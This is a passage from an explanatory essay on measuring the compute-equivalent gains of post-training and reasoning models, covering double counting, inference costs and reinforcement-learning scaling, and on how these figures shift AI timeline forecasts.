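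Dividing 16 by 3 doesn't isolate the contribution of post-training either, since the two estimates cover different years, models and tests. MIRI also measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that some model already has, rather than progress at the frontier. Developers can catch up partly by learning from the more capable model.

A forecaster could avoid some of the overlap by using a single rate that covers all training. The writer who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10 times a year after accounting for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That interval is wide enough to include all three main estimates above, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day. But a forecaster who uses it doesn't need a separate term for gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

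The same gain can also be counted as both better algorithms and more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post whose writer disclaims any expertise in the subject, gives an example. A company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips. The connections between the chips become a bottleneck, and the rate falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers' work could be described as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but a count of the operations the chips perform already includes it. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem if its compute is counted as training compute and its results are counted again as a post-training gain.

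### Better data and distillation

The same training data can count in different rows. Suppose a developer pays experts to write a million worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the developer adds them to the pretraining text, the improvement belongs to the algorithmic row, as better pretraining, but if the developer uses them for fine-tuning, it counts as a post-training enhancement. Ouyang and colleagues combined the two stages, using eight pretraining examples for every attempt at a prompt during reinforcement learning.

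Developers can also move data, such as the worked solutions, from fine-tuning to pretraining. The base model then improves, and the remaining fine-tuning probably adds less. A forecaster who updates the algorithmic row but keeps the old fine-tuning multiplier counts the solutions twice.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a large model to reason step by step, then puts its answers into the pretraining text of a smaller model. The smaller base model then acquires some of the abilities that the larger one gained in post-training. An estimate of pretraining progress would include that gain, but the smaller model's FLOP count would leave out the compute used for the larger one.

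How much this matters depends on how much of recent progress came from data, which researchers dispute. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of it did. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which they would be unlikely to do if it brought no benefit. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different, and better data could help explain the gain.

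Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute much of the measured progress to scaling up two old improvements, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The two explanations partly concern different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on the same text and measured how well the models predicted it, so their experiments couldn't detect a gain from better data. Millidge's argument applies mainly to benchmark scores, which developers can raise with data that resembles the tests. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right but isn't sure that either accounts for the full rate. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which suggests that data isn't the whole explanation. But capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains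 that more easily than scale does. A forecaster should probably assume that data contributes a good deal to recent rates of software progress, but can't say how much of that contribution belongs to post-training.

It is easier to measure a total than to divide it. Nanochat, a small model whose code is public, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

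6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

The four factors are guesses, and other sets would fit equally well. But they have to multiply to 600, so a guess that is too high for data requires a lower guess for another factor. When forecasters instead estimate each factor separately and multiply them, nothing corrects for the overlaps.

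According to the same post, training on human feedback, long reasoning and tools are important changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency, so they may not belong in such a product. That seems too strong for tests on which researchers can find a compute equivalent, such as the school mathematics problems in the survey, but it fairly describes abilities that no bare model has.

### An experiment that would test the sum

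Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that use one family of compute-optimal models, benchmarks chosen in advance and different combinations of enhancements. For two enhancements, A and B, this means testing four versions of each model: the bare model, one with A, one with B and one with both. Researchers would first fit a curve to the bare models' scores and convert each enhanced score into a multiplier. They could then calculate

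I = log₁₀ m(A and B) − log₁₀ m(A) − log₁₀ m(B)

If I is zero, the gains can be added in OOMs. A negative value means the enhancements overlap, and a positive one means they reinforce each other. At −0.5, multiplying the separate gains would overstate the joint gain by a factor of about 3. Repeating the test at several model sizes and on several kinds of task would show whether the individual gains and I vary with either.

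Testing every combination doubles the number of versions with each added enhancement. AlphaCode's six enhancements would need 64 versions at each model size, whereas Li and colleagues tested seven. Researchers could reuse the same base model for all 64, so the extra work would be in fine-tuning and testing. They could also test only the bare model, each enhancement alone, each pair and the full set, which takes 23 versions but could miss interactions among three or more enhancements. They would need to tune the settings for each combination separately, or they could mistake the effect of a poor setting for an overlap. Some combinations also make no sense, such as clustering with a single program.

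Combinations are harder to test because they need even larger bare models for comparison than single enhancements do. If two enhancements are each equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute and their gains multiply, checking this directly requires a bare model with 100 times the compute of the enhanced model. Researchers therefore can't run the full test on the largest models and would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. They would also need precise measurements. If each multiplier has a standard error of 0.15 OOMs and the errors are independent, I has a standard error of about 0.26, so an overlap smaller than a factor of about 3 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

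Forecasters who only want the total gain could use a simpler experiment that compares models with and without all the techniques at several model sizes. This would count any overlap between the techniques only once, though it would not show which ones mattered.

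## Reasoning models: gains that also cost compute

The compute-equivalent gain measures only performance, so an enhancement can have a high gain even if it makes every answer take twenty times as much compute. The fifth premise is therefore that enhancements use no extra resources, or that forecasters count those resources separately. Reasoning models are the most important test of this premise because they use extra compute both in training and each time they answer.

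### Reasoning training and longer thinking

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers software can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training makes the successful chains of thought more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), for example, the models attempted each mathematics problem 16 times.

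The developer spends the compute for this training once, but the training also teaches the model to make good use of longer chains of thought, which take more compute every time the model answers. A language model performs about the same number of operations for each token it generates, so ten times as many tokens take roughly ten times the inference compute.

### Estimating the gain

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the CEG of early reasoning models in four steps:

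1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of several ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that maps pretraining compute to score.
3. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Divide that figure by the ordinary model's training compute.

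For example, if each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer, a reasoning model that raises the score from 50% to 75% has a CEG of 10.

Comparing o1-high (o1 on its highest thinking setting) with GPT-4o gave a CEG of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and for Anthropic's Claude models. The gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

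As with other enhancements, the gain depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks. Reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10% of the benchmarks, but more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The effect is still broader than that of many earlier enhancements. However, Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks tend to have definite, easily checked answers, and reasoning models do best on such tasks.

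The estimates also depend on guesses about which models are related. Ho and Berg treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is plausible, since Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but any other improvements Anthropic made would be counted as gains from reasoning. Similarly, o3 may come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg also had few models to fit the curves with, and some of those models may have been trained on test questions.

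Better pretraining methods bias the estimate in the other direction. Newer models in a family tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods, so a curve fitted to compute alone makes extra compute look more effective than it is. Matching the reasoning model then seems to take less compute than it actually would, and the CEG comes out too low.

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain but consider them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. That seems right, and it means a forecaster who adds 1 OOM for reasoning could be wrong by a full OOM in either direction, even before accounting for the compute used to generate the answers.

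### What each answer costs

Users can switch extended thinking on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it's possible to divide the gain into two parts. Let m be the model's CEG over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off, and M its CEG with thinking on. The gain from training is then m, and the gain from longer thinking is M/m. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed roughly equally, so a tenfold gain breaks down as follows:

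| Source | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | about 3.2 times (0.5 OOMs) | probably less than 20% more training compute, paid once |
| Longer thinking | about 3.2 times (0.5 OOMs) | 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, paid with every answer |

A larger model could provide the second gain with much less compute per answer than longer thinking. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model with 3.2 times the training compute takes about 1.8 times as much compute to run, while longer thinking takes 10 to 20 times as much. The first gain also came with more compute per answer, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking on, it therefore wrote roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

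Whether reasoning is a cheap way to get a tenfold gain depends on how much people use the model. Let T be the compute needed to train the ordinary model, and I the compute it would use to answer questions over its lifetime. A model with ten times the pretraining would cost 10T to train and about 3.2I to run. A reasoning model might cost 1.2T to train and, with 30 times as many tokens per answer, 30I to run. The totals are equal when

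10T + 3.2I = 1.2T + 30I

which gives I ≈ T/3. Below that level of use, reasoning is cheaper overall, and above it the larger model is. With 20 times as many tokens the break-even point is about half of T, and with 60 times it is about a sixth.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. If every answer used extended thinking, reasoning would therefore be more expensive than additional pretraining. But models can save long thinking for hard problems. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes training a model to respond quickly to easy requests and to think about hard ones until it has a satisfactory answer. The additional pretraining also may not be possible, since Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pretrain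 a frontier model with many orders of magnitude more compute.

The compute needed to run a model also limits how many copies a company can use. With a fixed supply of chips, it could run about nine times as many copies of the larger model as of a reasoning model that writes 30 times as many tokens, even though the two have the same effective compute.

### Ord's case that most of the gain is inference

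Ord argues that longer thinking contributed considerably more than half of the improvement. He used Epoch AI's data and the same pair of Claude models, but compared them at equal output lengths. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it at its own token count. He attributed this difference to training and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

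| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output | Corresponding split of a tenfold CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 1.5 × 6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | 2.4 × 4.2 |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.2 × 8.3 |

The last column divides a tenfold gain in proportion to the points, which assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord acknowledges that this trend cannot continue to 100%, but he finds that training still contributes less than longer output when he fits S-shaped curves instead.

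Ord's method accounts for compute better because it doesn't attribute gains from longer output to training. But neither method measures what longer output would have achieved without the training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, in which case the 28-point gain on MATH required both the training and the longer output. A forecaster can avoid dividing the credit by recording the whole gain along with the number of tokens it requires.

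Ord also expects further progress to depend mainly on inference. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, the mathematics exam that Mock AIME imitates. About 100 times the inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. From these and similar charts, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

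Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but gives little weight to the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and developers have probably found better training methods since. In experiments at much smaller scales, Khatri and colleagues' method improved scores more than twice as fast as an earlier standard one. Reinforcement learning also lets models complete some tasks that no amount of thinking let them do before.

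Ord's calculation has another weak step. He estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take roughly 1,000 times the inference compute, or a million times the reinforcement-learning compute. He cites Jones's work on the board game Hex for the inference figure, but the ratio of 1.2 OOMs quoted earlier would give about 250. Ord's own rule for converting inference compute to reinforcement-learning compute would then give about 60,000, which is still enormous but 16 times smaller than his estimate.

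### Replies about falling costs and training on the results

Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs are temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each token cost more with GPT-5.2, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 times too much would become affordable in about one and a half to two years.

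This is a good reason not to treat today's inference cost as permanent, but forecasts about the best available models still have to include that cost. By the time one capability becomes cheap, the newest models are using long chains of thought on harder tasks. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may partly reflect small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and such small models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips and training methods, so a forecaster who counts those in other rows can't also use them to offset the inference cost.

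Another objection is that a model may use more inference simply because its tasks are larger. A task that takes a person a week will probably require more tokens than one that takes an hour, however the developer trained the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term "inference scaling" only when a gain comes from raising the AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. By that definition, a model that completes longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost has improved without inference scaling. The distinction matters for long projects, but less for the Claude comparison, in which both models answered the same questions.

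Extra inference can also produce a lasting improvement if developers train on the results. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord himself describes this process, called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model think for a long time to produce better answers than it could give quickly (amplification), then trains a model to give answers of that quality with less thinking (distillation). The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model on harder problems. Ord says the effects could range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce more capable successors.

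If this works, the extra compute is needed once, during training, rather than for every answer. The old multiplier may then be too large for the next base model, as with data that developers move from fine-tuning to pretraining. Ho and Berg encountered this problem with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, was trained partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Comparing V3 with the final R1 would therefore leave out whatever V3 had already gained from reasoning.

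### Counting reinforcement learning twice

Reinforcement learning itself takes compute, which some totals for training compute already include. Let P be a model's pretraining compute and R the compute for its reinforcement learning, and let m be the CEG of the finished model over the base model. By definition, its effective compute is m × P. A forecaster who starts from total training compute and applies the same multiplier gets

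m × (P + R) = (1 + R/P) × m × P

so the result is too high by a factor of 1 + R/P. The forecaster can fix this by using pretraining compute alone, or by dividing the multiplier by 1 + R/P.

The error was negligible for early reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so the total would be about 4% too high. If the two stages used equal compute, the total would be double the correct figure.

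The compute needed to scale up reinforcement learning changes in the same way. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute. A tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%, and a second tenfold increase raises it by about 80%. A third raises it by a factor of 5.5, or 0.74 OOMs. All three might improve the model equally, even though the third requires far more additional compute than the first. A forecaster who extends the early gains as a separate row, on top of normal growth in training compute, would assume that developers can keep getting them with almost no extra compute.

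### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

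Epoch AI explains this as a choice about how to allocate limited compute. Until reasoning models appeared, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same performance at about a ninth of the total cost.

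The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure. Epoch AI says it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. It is close to Ho and Berg's central estimate and may not be independent of it. It is also a saving at fixed performance, which equals the gain at fixed compute only if the performance curves are parallel.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, experimental compute and training data while competitors were catching up. Pretraining may still have been working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted.

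Judged by training compute alone, GPT-5 would look like a step backwards. But a forecaster who added a reasoning multiplier to the usual 100-fold growth in compute would have expected far too much, because OpenAI used the new techniques partly to avoid the cost of a larger model. The rows of the three-part count are presented as separate sources of growth, but a developer with a fixed budget can increase one by cutting another.

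The figures for GPT-5 also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Growth that fast soon requires a larger total budget, so Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the growth couldn't last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

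### Reinforcement-learning compute in 2026

Developers now vary widely in how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that major capability gains are coming from increases in reinforcement-learning compute. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model to make Composer 1.5, and says that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into reinforcement learning and other additional training on an open base model, so total compute was about 6.7 times the base model's. If the additional training had a CEG of 10, the finished model would match a base model trained with 10 times the compute. Multiplying total compute by the CEG would overstate this as 67 times.

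At the Chinese company Xiaomi, the share seems much smaller. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two of its models, gives the cost of reinforcement learning as $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so their training compute depends on how many parameters are active for each token. The larger model has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute.

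A dollar buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because chips are idle more of the time. Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges and of its assumed chip prices, pretraining Xiaomi's larger model would have cost about $19 million. Reinforcement learning would then have cost about 14% as much as pretraining but used only 7% as many FLOP. Both percentages are rough, because Xiaomi may use different chips or pay different prices. Spending shares therefore probably exaggerate the double counting for a forecaster who measures training compute in FLOP.

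Xiaomi also reports that reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 58.4% to 72.6% and the smaller model's from 48.7% to 65.7%. The larger model had used about 1.75 times as much pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve through the two models' scores before reinforcement learning gives a CEG of 2.5 to 3 for each model.

But nearly half of the smaller model's pretraining tokens came from a stage that mixed text with images, video and audio, compared with a tenth for the larger model. Counting only the text stage raises the compute ratio between the models to 2.9 and the CEG to about 6 or 7. Two models aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

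Inference accounted for more than half of the larger model's reinforcement-learning cost, with 43.8% spent on generating attempts and 12.7% on grading them. Xiaomi designed the grading partly to favour shorter solutions. Reinforcement learning can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them, so its gains don't always require more compute per answer.

The returns to reinforcement learning also have limits that a constant multiplier leaves out. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the success rate rises with reinforcement-learning compute, C, for a fixed model and set of problems. They fitted the formula

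gain = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C_mid is the compute that achieves half the maximum gain and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid takes the model from 50% to 91% of the maximum gain. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points more. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

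The highest achievable success rate depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. No amount of extra reinforcement-learning compute would let the less precise version reach 61%, so the improvement has no finite compute equivalent.

Performance after reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models reached substantially higher limits. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's prediction error through further pretraining improved its performance after reinforcement learning. A developer who cuts pretraining to free compute for reinforcement learning may therefore reduce what the reinforcement learning can achieve, and a multiplier measured on the better base model would be too high for the one with less pretraining.

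## Effects on timeline forecasts

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will be able to do a certain job once effective compute has grown by 6 OOMs. If training compute and algorithms each add 0.5 OOMs a year, that will take 6 years. A one-off post-training gain of 1 OOM shortens the wait to 5 years. If post-training instead adds 0.5 OOMs every year, the total grows by 1.5 OOMs a year and the wait is 4 years. In general,

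T = (D − G) / (c + a + u)

where D is the distance to the target, G is any one-off gain, and c, a and u are the yearly growth from compute, algorithms and post-training, all in OOMs.

This calculation depends on the sixth premise, that total effective compute predicts the capability that matters. The target has to be 6 OOMs away wherever those OOMs come from. If reasoning training raises scores on mathematics tests but does little for the job being forecast, a model can gain 6 OOMs of effective compute and still be unable to do that job.

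### How far the date moves

Many of the errors in earlier sections directly change the number of years in a timeline forecast. The table starts from the 6-year case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from early reasoning training | 0 to 2 OOMs | 6 to 4 |
| One-off gain from Minerva's fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark | 0.7 to 3.2 OOMs | 5.3 to 2.8 |
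| Growth in training compute | 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs a year | 6 to 5 |
| Software progress, in place of the 0.5 for algorithms | 3 to 60 times a year | 6.1 to 2.6 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the source of the higher figure for training compute, growth of about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects the published estimates that give the range for software progress. Software progress affects the forecast date the most, and some of the higher estimates already include part of the gain from post-training.

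An error in a one-off gain shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far away the target is, while an error in a yearly rate shifts it more when the target is farther away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which also used effective compute, had a median of about 2050. Epoch AI cites Scott Alexander's argument that that date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

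Forecasters can also include post-training without listing it as a separate factor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. At that rate, the 6 OOMs take 6 years. The paper also cites an estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms, which would raise the total to 22.5 times a year and shorten the time to 4.4 years. The higher estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it includes some post-training, while the factor of 3 does not.

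### Steps and rates

Suppose that reasoning training added 1 OOM over the past two years, while compute and algorithms added 2. Two forecasters accept these figures and agree that 3 of the original 6 OOMs remain. One expects post-training to keep adding 0.5 OOMs a year, so she predicts another 2 years. The other thinks the gain was a single step, so he predicts another 3. More accurate measurement can't resolve their disagreement, because they disagree only about whether the gain will happen again. Their forecasts differ more for distant targets. With 9 OOMs remaining, they would predict 6 years and 9 years.

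Recent data may contain a step caused by the scale-up of reinforcement learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), notes that METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) has grown faster since 2024. He thinks the most likely reason is that companies began scaling up reinforcement learning rapidly. They can't continue at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expects growth to slow towards its long-run average.

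His version of the model puts the Automated Coder in 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially. The date moves to 2030 if they keep doubling about every four months, as they seem to have done since the growth in reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that limits on scaling reinforcement learning could soon slow the growth in AI capabilities, which was exceptional in 2024 and 2025.

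Forecasters have since come to expect faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he expects it to be faster. His reasons include a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and easy improvements to scaffolds. If he is right, total effective compute could keep growing even if reasoning gave only a one-time gain, because another source of growth would have replaced it.

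A series of steps can also average out to a rate. If developers find a new technique worth 1 OOM every two years on average, the long-run rate is 0.5 OOMs a year, but that rate is a poor guide over short periods. If such discoveries arrive at random, there is about a 14% chance of none in four years, which would leave a forecaster 2 OOMs short of the target on the date they expected to reach it. Only a few steps of this size have occurred, such as training on human feedback and reasoning training, so any estimate of their frequency is weak.

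### An attempt to estimate the yearly rate

In March 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how quickly post-training gains accumulate. They wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, and described it as unfinished work with a lot of guesswork. Their method had five steps:

1. Collect the CEGs of about 20 techniques, mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues.
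2. Adjust each CEG to represent an "average task". For example, they put the gain from web browsing at 20 for answering questions, decided that this kind of task made up two-fifths of the average, and used 8.
3. Combine similar techniques, with an exponent to allow for overlap. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, so it raised the running total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.
4. Combine the five types of technique. The type with the largest gain counts in full, the next is raised to the power of 0.6, the next to 0.6², and so on.
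5. Fit a line to the total over time.

The line rises by 1 OOM a year. In the worked example, adding this growth to that from compute and algorithms would cut the wait from 6 years to 3.

The second step averages factors instead of orders of magnitude (OOMs). If two-fifths of tasks see a 20x gain and the rest see none, averaging in OOMs gives 20^0.4, or about 3.3, instead of 8.

The exponent of 0.6 in the fourth step matters even more. Multiplying their final totals for the five types in full gives almost 9 OOMs, and the exponent reduces this to about 4.7. They chose 0.6 by judgement, although they had estimates for one pair of scaffolds, separately and together, on a question-answering test. Those scaffolds gave gains of about 4 and 400 separately and about 1,850 together, slightly more than the product. Exponents between 0.3 and 0.8 give rates of 0.6 to 1.6 OOMs a year, so the wait could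 range from 3.8 down to 2.3 years.

They also estimated their rate for a different purpose from timeline forecasting. They wanted to know how much more capable a base model might become after someone releases or steals it, as people keep adding enhancements to it. Adding that rate to growth in compute assumes that every new base model benefits equally from all the earlier techniques. The rate also can't continue indefinitely for one model. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps GPT-2's total gain on that task at less than 4 OOMs. At 1 OOM a year, GPT-2 would reach the cap within four years.

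They also define an enhancement as something that costs at most 10% as much as the original training. This definition excludes much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, such as the additional training behind Composer 2.5.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the average task is poorly defined and that the CEG becomes less meaningful over longer periods. If an unenhanced model has to grow by several OOMs, someone must decide which other changes to its training are allowed. Forbidding all of them makes the CEG enormous, but allowing some requires a rule for separating adjustments from new algorithms. They tentatively recommend forecasting trends in performance directly, which avoids converting each technique into compute.

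### From OOMs to human ability

Forecasters also have to convert total effective compute into gains in what AI can do. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so 6 OOMs would take 5 years. He guesses that each OOM improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a profession. One SD is the difference between the median person and someone better than 84% of the profession. He assumes that each OOM also provides three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25 times as fast.

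One basis for this conversion is how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare on exams. GPT-4's scores were higher by between 0.5 SDs (on the SAT) and 1.4 SDs (on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam). Greenblatt treats this as about 1 SD overall and estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute.

Greenblatt also compares three reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. In competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics exam, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that o1 had about ten times the effective compute of o1-preview in reinforcement learning. He concludes that these results match his estimate of 1 SD per OOM.

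But a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute may raise effective compute by more or less than tenfold. In the earlier example, where reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase adds only 0.04 OOMs to total training compute. A gain of one SD from that increase would imply 27 SDs per OOM. A valid comparison requires the CEG of the extra reinforcement learning on the same tests. If the CEG was 10, the result is 1 SD per OOM. If it was 3, the result is about 2, and if it was 100, the result is 0.5. Competitive programming and mathematics are also tasks on which reasoning training helps most.

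The agreement between the two comparisons therefore adds little support to the conversion. Greenblatt himself gives it huge error bars. He gets a higher figure, perhaps 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, from AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. He thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead while playing. That search uses inference compute, so the conversion also depends on how a forecaster accounts for the compute used on each answer.

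Treating the two kinds of compute as equal would greatly shorten a timeline forecast. At the rate of tenfold every four months mentioned earlier, reinforcement-learning compute grows by 3 OOMs a year. A forecaster who added this to the usual 1 OOM would predict that the target is 18 months away.

Greenblatt also suggests avoiding the conversion by estimating progress in years at the current overall rate, then extrapolating some measure of ability over that many years. If AI improved by 3 SDs in the last two years, it should improve by another 3 SDs in the next two at the same pace, however many OOMs of effective compute each period contained.

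### How the AI Futures Model uses effective compute

The AI Futures Model multiplies training compute by software efficiency. It has no separate term for post-training, so software efficiency includes any post-training gain that improves measured capability. Forecasters therefore don't have to multiply a list of compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), but they still need a measure of capability to estimate software efficiency.

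In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. The forecasters say that effective compute cannot be defined without a measure of capability, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". They assume that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and they put its level at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

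With these assumptions, the number of OOMs hardly matters for a simple forecast. Suppose the target is 60 points away and scores rise by 15 points a year. If a forecaster counts post-training as 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year and each OOM is worth 10 points, so the target is 6 OOMs, or 4 years, away. Leaving post-training out reduces growth to 1 OOM a year but raises the value of each OOM to 15 points, so the target is 4 OOMs away, which still takes 4 years.

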